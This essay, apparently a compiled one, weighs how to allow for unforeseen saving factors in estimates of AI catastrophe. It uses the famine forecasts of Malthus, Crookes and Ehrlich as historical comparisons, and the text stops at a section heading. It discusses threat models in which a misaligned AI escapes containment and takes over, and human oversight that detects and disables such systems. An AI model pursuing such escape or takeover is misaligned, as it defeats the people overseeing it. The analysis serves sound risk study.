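# Allowing for unforeseen factors in estimates of AI catastrophe

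## Arguments from many routes, and factors that would block them all

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence will more likely than not kill everyone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who is unsure what to think, remarked in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. The highest estimates depend a good deal on the form of the argument behind them. People who give these estimates see many separate ways for things to go badly, and think any one of them would be enough.

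People have been this sure of disaster before. Thomas Malthus and, much later, Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to end in famine. Their arguments looked about as hard to escape as those for AI catastrophe, but their predictions were wrong. Anyone who estimates the risk from AI therefore has to decide whether to assign some probability to a saving factor that nobody has thought of yet, and if so, how much.

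A *route* is one way advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several classifications of these routes, one of which divides them into malicious use, a race between developers, failures inside organisations, and rogue AI. A *disjunctive argument* concludes that catastrophe is likely because any one of several routes would be enough to cause it.

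Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) argues that there are many pathways to AI catastrophe, each sufficient by itself, so blocking one of them does not make anyone safe. Sotala was answering a common complaint that the danger depended on a chain of events, in which an AI would have to escape containment, then grow powerful enough to take over the world, then do so before anyone noticed. Every added link makes such a chain less probable.

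Both conjunctive and disjunctive models are in use. In the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's conjunctive model, catastrophe follows only if six conditions all hold. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts this with disjunctive models, in which any one of several routes is enough. The total probability in Carlsmith's model can never exceed that of its least likely condition, while the total in a disjunctive model can never fall below that of its most likely route. Adding conditions lowers a conjunctive estimate and adding routes raises a disjunctive one, which is a reason to be wary of long lists in both kinds of model.

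### Soares's case for more than 90%

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do anything a human can do. His figure covers only misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. He excluded deliberate misuse because he thought it much more manageable if everything else had gone well.

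Soares starts with the conditions for survival. There must be some way of using early AGI that stops anyone else from destroying the world with theirs. A leading organisation must know of it, accept it, and have enough time, which probably means a lead of several years or unusually cautious rivals. Governments must not wreck the attempt. The technical problem of alignment must be solvable in time, by people who are central to building the system, who foresee every lethal problem, and who do much of their work before there is an AGI to study. The organisation that builds AGI must also be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and must avoid leaking the technology or splitting into rival teams.

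The argument is disjunctive in the sense that failure at any of these points is a route to catastrophe. Soares calls it a toy model and grants that some requirements could stand in for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. He was still confident in October 2026, when he told a podcast that he saw a better than even chance that humanity does not have a decade left. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that he compared his position to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure of the result but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate.

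### What a shared factor does to the total

An invented case shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe, and suppose they are independent, so that finding one of them closed is no evidence about the other four. Humanity survives only if all five stay closed. The chance of that is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 8%, and so

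P(catastrophe) = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

The combined chance of catastrophe is about 92% only because the five routes are assumed to be independent. If they always opened or closed together, it would be 40%, the same as for each route alone.

A *common-mode defeater* (a defeater, for short) is a single factor that, if real, would block every route at once. If a defeater has a 30% chance of being real, and the 40% figures hold when it is not, the probability of catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.92, or about 65%, because catastrophe requires the defeater to be absent and at least one route to be open. Ten routes instead of five would raise the total to 69.6%, but no number of routes could raise it above 70%.

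Someone might object that the 40% figures had already taken the defeater into account. In that case each route must have a 57% chance where the defeater is absent (0.4 divided by 0.7), and the total comes to 69%. The cap holds either way, because it follows from the definition alone. If a defeater blocks every route, catastrophe can happen only where there is no defeater:

P(catastrophe) ≤ 1 − P(defeater).

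The bound requires no assumption about independence, but it does assume that the factor blocks every route, including those nobody has listed. A weaker factor would lower the estimate less. If it only cut the probability of each of the five routes from 40% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 41% where the factor was present and 77% overall.

Soares anticipated this objection. He agrees that his requirements are correlated, chiefly because a civilisation generally competent enough to meet one of them could probably meet others. He also accepts the bound, writing that however many problems he lists, his estimate of humanity's chance of survival cannot drop below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will become. He says this is the one variable he knows of that could invalidate the whole argument. He doubts that it will, and points to the American response to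 COVID, when the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

Soares then adds a separate chance that his model is "way off-base for some reason". This possibility deserves more attention than the post gives it. An estimate above 90% leaves less than 10% for all defeaters combined, including humanity's unexpected competence and every reason Soares has not thought of.

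### The defeaters people have listed

Competence is a listed defeater, meaning that someone has described it and can argue about its probability, whereas an *unforeseen defeater* is on nobody's list when the estimate is made. Listed defeaters are easier to find by looking for premises that all the routes share. Titotal, a commenter on Soares's post, pointed out that the list depends on an unstated premise of this kind, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. If that premise is false, none of the failures Soares describes need be fatal.

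Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, answered that human intelligence is a low bar. He wrote that evolution never selected human brains for science, and that the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed some 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes this premise disjunctive too, arguing that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would let AI outperform humans quickly. This is a fair answer to doubts about a single advantage, but it doesn't address a factor that would blunt all of them, such as a hard limit on what any mind can achieve without slow physical experiments.

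*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, gives the fullest list of defeaters. It starts with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, and the timescale is a few thousand years. Humanity survives only if one of the premises fails, and the paper describes four ways that could happen, which it calls survival stories.

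- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Against this, the authors cite the steady gains from larger investments of computing power, and add that millions of merely human-level AIs in charge of weapons and the economy might be dangerous enough.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research. The difficulty is that developers are in a race, and a ban would have to hold everywhere, more or less for good. The authors think accidents are among the likelier causes of a ban.
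- *Alignment*: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. The authors expect competition for resources, and human attempts to control the systems, to push the other way.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any system that aims at humanity's destruction. Here the trouble is time, since small risks add up over thousands of years.

The two plateaus come closest to being full common-mode defeaters. Technical plateau, as defined, would rule out both misuse by terrorists and rogue AI. Alignment, at least in the everyday sense, is a less complete defence, because an AI that faithfully serves its user could serve a terrorist. Alignment would still defeat an argument like Soares's, which concerns only misalignment.

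To get a probability, Cappelen and his co-authors treat the stories as four biased coins, tossed in order. Heads on any toss saves humanity; four tails destroy it. Each coin's bias is the chance that the story comes true given that the earlier ones have failed, and the probability of destruction, often written P(doom), is the product of the four chances of failure. The authors work through several imaginary estimators:

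| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measured. Modest disagreements about each story multiply into enormous ones about the total. The paper commits only to a significant risk, "say at least 5%", and argues that it is hard to get below that. Someone who sees an 80% chance of at least one of the two plateaus must still give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of succeeding if neither plateau happens, to keep P(doom) under 5%. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the challenges behind these numbers, arguing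 that the paper has not shown that powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity at all.

The same scheme gives a sense of how strong Soares's claim is. To reach 90%, an estimator would have to give each story a chance of about 2.6% on average, even after supposing that the earlier ones had failed. (The comparison is loose, since Soares was writing about a human lifetime and about misalignment alone.)

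### If the list is incomplete

All these totals assume that the four stories cover every way of surviving. The authors say one could add an option for "other survival stories", but they leave that to the reader. They see no obvious reason why it would vindicate the strong optimist.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, thinks the gap matters more than that. If the list omits a way of surviving, the method overestimates the risk, so its result is only an upper bound. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. The original paper had mentioned such a world as a limiting case of oversight. But Dung argues that a scenario affects the estimate only if the estimator had it in mind when choosing a number for oversight. For the same reason, he does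 not think a catch-all entry solves the problem, since nobody can judge the probability of a group of scenarios without some idea of what is in it.

Cappelen and colleagues replied in December 2025. They accepted the many-systems world as a fifth story and agreed that in principle their method yields an upper bound, but they doubted that the overestimate is large. They compared the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You think of illness, a better party, or a babysitter who cancels. The friend could stay away for a reason you had not considered, but that would be odd.

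The list may cover most of the probability, but the party comparison seems to give little reason to think so. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, whereas nobody has seen even one civilisation live through the arrival of superhuman AI.

Some people do put a number on the possibilities they haven't listed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, set up a play-money prediction market on Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, in which traders bet on what the reason for a good outcome would be. In one undated snapshot, 16% was on something wonderful that none of the listed options describes well. That figure assumes a good outcome, so for someone who thinks a good outcome is 10% likely, it comes to 1.6 percentage points. It doesn't help decide whether 10% is the right figure. Yudkowsky also included a warning with the market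 that splitting one side of a question into many named possibilities leads people to give that side too much probability. He was warning about lists of ways things could go well, but the same problem applies equally to lists of ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

An estimator who takes Dung's point seriously will want to set aside some probability for the argument being wrong or incomplete. This *reserve* enters the final estimate through a weighted average, and it need not lower that estimate. Dung notes that lists of ways humanity could be destroyed can also have gaps, which make an estimate too low. An *accelerant*, a factor that makes several routes more likely at once or opens new ones, can be missing from everyone's list just as easily as a defeater can.

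## What undid the forecasts of famine and overpopulation

People usually cite failed forecasts of famine as evidence for keeping a reserve for unforeseen factors, and for thinking that it should lower the estimate. Malthus in 1798, the chemist William Crookes in 1898 and the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1968 all gave strong reasons to expect hunger on a huge scale, but far less occurred. Critics of AI pessimism like the comparison, and Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) casts Yudkowsky as a second Ehrlich. Crookes and Ehrlich both wrote about the very things that kept the famines away, so the conclusion people tend to draw, that something nobody had thought of prevented them, is mostly false in their cases. It is partly true of Malthus.

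### Malthus and the two ratios

Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, argued that population grows geometrically when nothing holds it back, while agriculture grows only arithmetically. He took 25 years as the doubling time, from the American experience, and supposed that food production could at best rise by the same fixed amount in every such period. If both start at 1, then after n periods

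population = 2ⁿ and food = 1 + n.

After 225 years, or nine periods, there would be 512 units of people and 10 units of food.

Malthus thought hunger would stop population growth long before it reached those 512 units. He described two kinds of check on population. Positive checks, such as famine and disease, raise the death rate. The preventive check lowers the birth rate, because people who foresee trouble feeding a family marry late or not at all. He gave no date for a disaster because he thought the pressure was permanent. He expected any gain in living standards to eventually go into supporting more people, most of whom would stay poor.

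By 2023, when his 225 years ended, world population had grown about eightfold, to some 8 billion, and people were far richer on average. Even on his pessimistic assumption about food, the supply would have grown tenfold, enough to feed them. Some of the gap between 512-fold and eightfold growth came from the checks he had described, since death rates stayed high in much of the world until the twentieth century. But the birth rate also fell, in a way he had not expected.

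The history blog ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) argues that Malthus's logic is airtight but all his premises are at least a little wrong. He was writing as Britain entered the demographic transition. In this transition, deaths fall first while births stay high, so the population grows quickly. Later births fall too, and growth slows. Malthus saw the first half and took it for the normal state of humanity. So far, every society that has gone through the transition has done so only once. World population will probably peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, a number that farmers can already feed.

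ACOUP also doubts that the Malthusian trap constrained earlier societies much. Farming populations grew slowly, and a new technique or new land could give them room to grow for centuries. In most places, another improvement, a plague or an invasion came before that room ran out.

Malthus had encountered the idea that falling births could prevent overpopulation. The Marquis de Condorcet, one of the writers he was answering, had suggested that people would one day choose to limit their families, but Malthus rejected as immoral the methods he thought Condorcet had in mind. William Godwin, whom Malthus was also answering, later wrote a long reply that was more hopeful about people's capacity to limit their numbers. Malthus's preventive check relied on fear of poverty, so prosperity should have weakened it. Instead, families had fewer children as societies became wealthier and better educated.

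Malthus had much less evidence about food production than about population growth. Chemists had isolated nitrogen only in 1772, and nobody in 1798 knew that the amount of nitrogen in the soil limits how much wheat an acre can grow.

### Crookes on wheat and nitrogen

By 1898 chemists did know this, and Crookes built his argument on it. As president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, he told its meeting in Bristol that all civilised nations stood "in deadly peril of not having enough to eat". In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, he counted 516.5 million people who lived on wheat bread, up from 371 million in 1871. They needed 2,324 million bushels a year for food and seed, but the latest harvest had produced 1,921 million. Grain left over from earlier years had covered most of the difference, and those reserves were practically gone.

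Crookes went through the wheat-growing countries one at a time and argued that new farmland could only postpone the shortage. The United States supplied a third of all wheat exports, but it had no suitable prairie left to plough and would itself be importing wheat within a generation. Siberian summers were too short. Canada had added fewer than 500,000 acres of wheat since 1884, despite high expectations. Argentina had frosts, locusts and too few farm workers. If every country extended its wheat fields as far as possible, he estimated, the world would gain about 100 million acres. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that land would produce 1,270 million bushels, just enough to cover population growth until 1931.

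Crookes was careful about his data. Where accounts conflicted, he used the less alarming figures, and he told his audience that the largest probable error would not appreciably affect his argument.

The other escape was to grow more on each acre, which required more "fixed" nitrogen, meaning nitrogen combined with other elements in a form that wheat roots can take up. An experimental wheat field at Rothamsted in England averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure, and 36.4 over the next thirteen with sodium nitrate and other minerals. But Crookes calculated that raising the world average to 20 bushels would take another 12 million tons of nitrate a year, ten times what Chile, the main source, was exporting. At that rate the Chilean deposits would last no more than four years. Gasworks produced too little ammonia, guano was nearly exhausted, and land sown with clover too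 often turned barren. British towns were flushing £16 million worth of fixed nitrogen into the sea every year, and nobody had a workable way to use the sewage to grow grain.

That left the air, which is mostly nitrogen in a form plants cannot use. Crookes called the fixation of this nitrogen one of the great discoveries awaiting chemists. He had shown in 1892 that a strong electric current could make air burn and produce nitric acid. From a later laboratory experiment, he estimated that cheap power from Niagara Falls could make nitrate for no more than £5 a ton, when the Chilean product cost £7 10s. He said the chemist would step in before the famine began. The Spectator of 10 September 1898 compared the address to the economist Stanley Jevons's prediction of a coal famine, but Crookes's address is better read as a warning than as a forecast, because he had proposed a remedy and estimated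 its price.

The remedy took a somewhat different form. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high pressure. Carl Bosch, at the chemical company BASF, turned this into an industrial process, and the first plant opened in 1913. The 12 million tons of nitrate that Crookes wanted contain about 2 million tons of nitrogen. Farmers now use more than 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year, which by common estimates grows the food for two-fifths to half of humanity.

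But by 1931 the bread-eating countries had a glut of wheat, most of it grown with little or no synthetic fertiliser, so synthetic nitrogen wasn't what saved them from famine. Farmers had found more good land than Crookes thought likely, and European birth rates were falling, whereas he had assumed that population would keep growing at the existing rate. He was also wrong about the United States. In 1966 it sent nine million tons of wheat to India alone, or about 300 million bushels, which is twice what Crookes gave as its yearly exports to the whole world.

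### Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s

The figure for those shipments to India comes from the best-known famine forecast, *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968), where Ehrlich cited it as a sign of how bad things had become. He opened the book by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

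He had plenty of evidence. World population was doubling about every 37 years, and in poor countries every 20 to 35. A country whose population doubles in 25 years must double its food, roads, power and doctors in that time just to maintain its standard of living. About 40% of people in the poor countries were under 15, so a huge generation would reach parenthood whatever happened to family size. Food production in those countries had stopped keeping up with population around 1958. Bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 then wiped out a decade of progress and left 2% less food per person worldwide in 1966 than the year before.

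The argument was also disjunctive. Ehrlich wrote that population growth must end in either a "birth rate solution" or a "death rate solution", and that the second could come through war, famine or pestilence. He imagined a virulent influenza killing 500 million people in a crowded, hungry world. He also sketched three scenarios for the next fifteen years or so. Two involved nuclear war, and in the third, the most optimistic, perhaps half a billion people starved. He challenged readers to write a more optimistic scenario that didn't involve food parcels from space.

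Like Crookes, he went through the ways out:

- *New land.* Most unfarmed land was unfarmed for good reasons. The Soviet attempt to grow grain on the dry plains of Kazakhstan had failed, and cleared soil in the Amazon could harden into something like rock within five years.
- *Water from the sea.* On the rosiest predictions, desalination plants worldwide would supply a thirtieth of American needs in 1984.
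- *Food from the sea.* Large gains would require people to farm and eat plankton, and nobody knew how. At best the catch might double.
- *Family planning.* India had run an official programme for 16 years, during which its population growth had risen from about 1.3% a year to nearly 3%.
- *New wheat and rice.* These were "hopeful signs", but nobody was yet in a position to judge their potential.

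India's government hoped to grow all its own food by 1971. Ehrlich called that a fantasy and said he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would manage it by then, if ever.

Plant breeders had been working on that problem for more than two decades. Traditional wheat grows tall, and a lot of fertiliser makes its heads so heavy that the stalks fall over. The breeders produced short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry the extra grain. According to Macmillan's *Intensified Agriculture and the Green Revolution*, an American-led team in Mexico developed strains in the 1950s that let farmers double their yields, and American-backed scientists in the Philippines followed in the 1960s with a fast-growing "miracle rice". Both needed more fertiliser and water than the old crops. The spread of these seeds through Asia and Latin America, with the fertiliser and irrigation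 to support them, became known as the Green Revolution.

India's population grew by about a quarter between 1971 and 1981, from 548 million to 683 million, and the country did not run out of food. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* credits the new crop varieties, irrigation and fertiliser with making India self-sufficient, and reports that farmers had learned to grow three times as much wheat. Population growth hadn't slowed during the 1970s, so falling births can't explain why the predicted famine didn't happen that decade.

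Birth rates did fall over the longer run. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reported in 2008 that births per mother had dropped from 6 in 1972 to about 2.9 (figures that fit the developing countries better than the whole world). Ehrlich attributed the drop to schooling (especially of women), new jobs for women, easier access to contraception and the rising cost of large families. In 1968 he knew that industrial countries go through such a change, but he thought it would be extremely foolish to count on it in the rest of Asia, Africa or Latin America.

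### The famines that came, and the Ehrlichs' defence

Famine did kill large numbers of people in Biafra at the end of the 1960s, in Ethiopia and the Sahel in the early 1970s, in Bangladesh in 1974, in Cambodia later that decade, and in Ethiopia again in the mid-1980s. War or government policy played a large part in most of these famines, and drought in several. Famine deaths in the 1970s numbered several million at most. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019), famine killed 50 out of every 100,000 people each year in the 1960s, and 2.6 in the 1990s.

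That comparison makes the trend after 1968 look a little better than it was. A rate of 50 per 100,000 comes to about 16 million deaths over the decade, most of them from China's great famine, which was over by 1962. Even so, Ehrlich was wrong by a factor of roughly a hundred.

Counting deaths from ordinary hunger as well as famine would still leave the total far short of the hundreds of millions he forecast. He cited an estimate that at least 3.5 million people would starve in 1968, which comes to 35 million over ten years at that rate. He also forecast that the world death rate would rise, but it kept falling.

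Ehrlich's scenarios are easier to defend than his opening page. He told readers that the scenarios were "just possibilities, not predictions" and that none of them would come true as stated, but he attached no such caution to the opening page's claim that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s.

Ehrlich, who died in March 2026 aged 93, never gave up the main idea. Epstein notes that in a 1990 book he admitted his timing had been a little off but wrote that the bomb had now "detonated". In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, he and his wife Anne, who had worked with him on the original, argued that the book's basic message was even more important than it had been forty years earlier (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009). This defence has some force if the message is that growing numbers of people damage the natural systems they live on, but it doesn't justify the forecast, which gave a date and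 a death toll.

### The wager with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought more people would produce more good ideas, which would keep resources plentiful. In 1980 he offered Ehrlich a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $1,000 worth. Simon would pay the difference if the bundle's inflation-adjusted price rose over ten years, and they would pay him if it fell. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight?*, Simon first suggested $10,000 but cut the stake because he cared about the principle.

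In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, put the real fall in the price of the bundle at 36%. On $1,000, that is $360 in 1980 dollars, or about $576 in 1990 dollars.

Simon's win became a standard anecdote in economics textbooks, often as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) ran the same bet on the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade the two men happened to choose was one of the fifteen worst for him. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5% of the bets.

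The 99 periods are weaker evidence than 99 independent bets would be, because they overlap. The bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with the bet starting in 1951, and the record holds only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of just those decades, in which Simon would have won five of the ten by large margins. He would also have won a single bet over the whole century. The choice of end date matters too, because metal prices climbed steeply after 2000.

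Metal prices are a poor measure of what the two men disagreed about, because they move with the business cycle, cartels, wars and speculation. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that a price reflects how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how much of it is left. Ehrlich's side later proposed a second bet, on fifteen trends they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004. These included carbon dioxide levels, global temperature, air pollution in Asia and the number of species. Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare, as Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) recounts. The first bet is therefore weak evidence for either man. The harvests and death rates of the 1970s are much better evidence, and they count heavily against Ehrlich.

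### How one factor reached several routes

Each forecaster ruled out the possible solutions one by one, but the factors that mattered overcame many of the obstacles at once. Cheap fixed nitrogen raises the yield of existing farmland, which eases a shortage of new land, the exhaustion of old soil, the decline of Chilean nitrate and the loss of an exporter like the United States. Crookes's survey of a dozen countries would have carried little weight against it, because every entry assumed roughly the existing yields. High-yield seeds similarly overcame many of the obstacles on Ehrlich's list. If India can grow three times as much wheat on its existing fields, the infertility of the Amazon and the impossibility of farming plankton matter little.

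But higher yields only delay a food shortage if the population keeps growing. Doubling yields feeds one doubling of the population, which takes 20 to 35 years at the rates Ehrlich quoted for poor countries. Crookes's plan to raise yields from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would have covered about 37 years of growth at the rate the bread-eating population had increased since 1871. He admitted that the problem would return, and said that later generations could deal with it then.

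A fall in births slows population growth itself. If every child survived, six children per mother would triple a population each generation, while 2.9 would increase it by less than half. Lower birth rates also relieve pressures that fertiliser doesn't, such as the demand for water, housing and doctors, and reduce the crowding that Ehrlich thought would bring back plague. But they take effect slowly, because the parents of the next twenty years have already been born. The crops prevented famine in the 1970s, and lower birth rates are the reason it need not return later, but either one alone would have done much less.

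None of these factors was a complete common-mode defeater, since people can still starve in a world with plenty of food. Crookes had worried that an enemy might cut off Britain's wheat in wartime. In the First World War, civilians went hungry under blockade in Germany, the home of the new ammonia process, where much of the ammonia went into explosives. The later famines in Biafra, Cambodia and Ethiopia were also caused more by war and bad government than by a worldwide shortage of grain. The defeaters made famine from a global shortage much less likely, but they did not remove the political causes of famine.

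### Which factors were on somebody's list

Few of these factors were unforeseen when the forecasts were made.

| Forecast | What changed the outcome | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Malthus, 1798 | Synthetic nitrogen and scientific plant breeding | Unlisted |
| Malthus, 1798 | Falling birth rates | Listed but underrated |
| Crookes, 1898 | New wheat land and continued American exports | Listed but underrated |
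| Crookes, 1898 | Nitrogen fixation | Called for by the forecaster |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | High-yield wheat and rice | Listed but underrated |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Falling birth rates | Called for by the forecaster |

The last row needs a qualification, because Ehrlich wanted lower birth rates more than anything. He thought governments would have to impose them if voluntary methods failed, and he had already dismissed family planning. Some countries did later use coercion, and Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, holds that Ehrlich's emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. Over most of the world, however, birth rates fell mainly because people wanted fewer children, a cause he had underrated.

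The sorting also depends on how specifically the entries on a list are described. Malthus listed "fewer births", but not births that fall as people get richer. A vague enough entry, however, would cover everything. Ehrlich cited a *Saturday Evening Post* editorial which concluded that American technology could perhaps feed the rest of the world indefinitely, and he called this an "absurd extreme of technological optimism". If that counts as listing the Green Revolution, then Malthus's opponents, who believed in the progress of knowledge, had listed synthetic fertiliser. This is Dung's difficulty with catch-all entries. "Technology" correctly describes what happened, but nobody in 1798 could have said how probable it was.

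Still, at any reasonable level of detail, the only clearly unlisted factor in the table is the one that arrived more than a century after the forecast. Crookes looked about thirty years ahead and Ehrlich ten or fifteen, and the factors that proved decisive over those periods were already known. These cases are therefore better evidence for giving more weight to the ways of avoiding catastrophe already on the list (in the AI case, a technical plateau or successful oversight) than for making a large allowance for ones nobody has imagined.

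Ehrlich admitted that nobody could yet judge the new seeds' potential, which should have left him unsure about the 1970s, but he wrote as if they had no chance of preventing the famines. Louis Bean, an agricultural forecaster he quoted, was more careful. Bean thought India's grain production had reached its maximum, and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years, which left a one-in-three chance that it would not. In 1970–71 India harvested about 108 million tonnes.

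## Whether failed forecasts of doom give a base rate for AI

The famines Ehrlich predicted are among many expected disasters that never came. Some critics of AI pessimism base their case on all these failed forecasts. Pessimists Archive wrote that "history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that fear of AI belongs to "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". Ben Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that it seems "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". His April 2026 essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, makes the case at greatest length, tracing predictions of technological doom from 1918 to the present.

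Put formally, the argument runs:

1. Confident forecasts of doom have nearly always failed.
2. The forecast of AI catastrophe is a forecast of this kind.
3. So it will probably fail too.

The argument from failed forecasts of doom relies on a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome among a set of past cases, called a *reference class*. Insurers use base rates to price a policy without knowing how a particular customer drives, but they have complete records of similar drivers, including those who crashed.

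If the argument worked for AI, it would avoid Dung's objection that nobody can judge the probability of an unnamed saving factor. A base rate counts how often a saving factor turned up in the past, whatever it was.

### Which forecasts people remember

The lists of failed forecasts mostly come from people who set out to collect failures. *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union Institute for Security Studies, includes Ehrlich and Malthus because they extended recent trends and left out a variable. Collecting failures is a sensible way to study mistakes, but it can't give a failure rate. If a writer picks ten failures from 100 confident forecasts of disaster, the failure rate among those ten will be 100% whether 90 of the 100 failed or only 15.

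When a forecast of disaster comes true, people remember the disaster but mostly forget the forecast. For example, lists of doomsayers rarely include the inshore fishermen in Newfoundland who warned in the 1980s that the cod were disappearing. Official estimates of the stock were much too high at the time. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, and some 30,000 people lost their work.

Covid is a more recent case. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that when people worried in early 2020 that the new virus could spread between humans, doctors answered that there was no evidence it could, but nobody had yet done the study. *Hiding in Plain Sight* attributes the failure to foresee the pandemic partly to political elites' optimism and preference for short-term results.

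The list of failed forecasts that CSIS published even includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as wrong because Covid killed 7 million over three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, which would make the pundit's forecast a little high at worst.

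The 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that people later generations mocked for fearing a new technology had often foreseen its effects correctly. In its account, the technology then changed what people valued, so their descendants didn't mind those effects. One difficulty with this defence is that its cases are also selected, and the harms in them are much smaller than the end of civilisation.

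Forecasts that were partly right are harder to score. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In the Second World War, bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, and about 7% of Europe's population died. Landau-Taylor points out in Palladium that the Thirty Years' War killed about the same share with pikes and muskets. Baldwin's literal forecast was false, as Landau-Taylor says, but anyone who dismissed it as panic would have been badly prepared for the bombing of 1940.

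A fair sample would start with forecasts written down before the outcome was known. It might include every prediction of mass death in certain newspapers and journals over a fixed period, including forgotten ones. Researchers would have to decide in advance how confident and severe a forecast must be to count, and by what date it must come true. They would also have to separate mistaken forecasts from warnings that people acted on. Programmers fixed the year-2000 bug before it could do much harm, and Palladium's list includes industrial pollution, which rich countries reduced by requiring factories to install filters and treat their waste.

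It would be worth collecting reassurances as well. The biologist T. H. Huxley said in 1883 that the cod fishery was probably inexhaustible.

None of the three critics has drawn a sample like this, and it seems nobody else has either. Landau-Taylor comes closest, because he has a rule for inclusion. The fear must have been that technology would destroy civilisation, and it must have won a mass following. He has about seven cases, several of which overlap: modern weapons between the wars, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

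The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for small records of this kind. If something has happened s times in n trials, and every underlying rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no disasters in seven trials, the chance of one in the eighth is 1/9, or about 11%. So even if all seven forecasts clearly failed, the record would be consistent with a risk that most people would find alarming.

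Some of the seven forecasts have never been tested. Nuclear winter is predicted to follow a large nuclear war, and there has been no such war, so its absence is not evidence against the forecast. Landau-Taylor does cite some indirect evidence against the models. Smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than expected.

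AI forecasts are also conditional. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument is about AI that can outmatch humanity, so years without such AI do not test it. Pessimists Archive quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before a forecaster concludes that his reason for expecting the end was wrong. Ehrlich had named a decade, so the answer was easy in his case. The question is still a partly fair challenge to undated forecasts, because a forecaster who never gives a date can always say that the event is yet to come.

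### When nobody would be left to record a success

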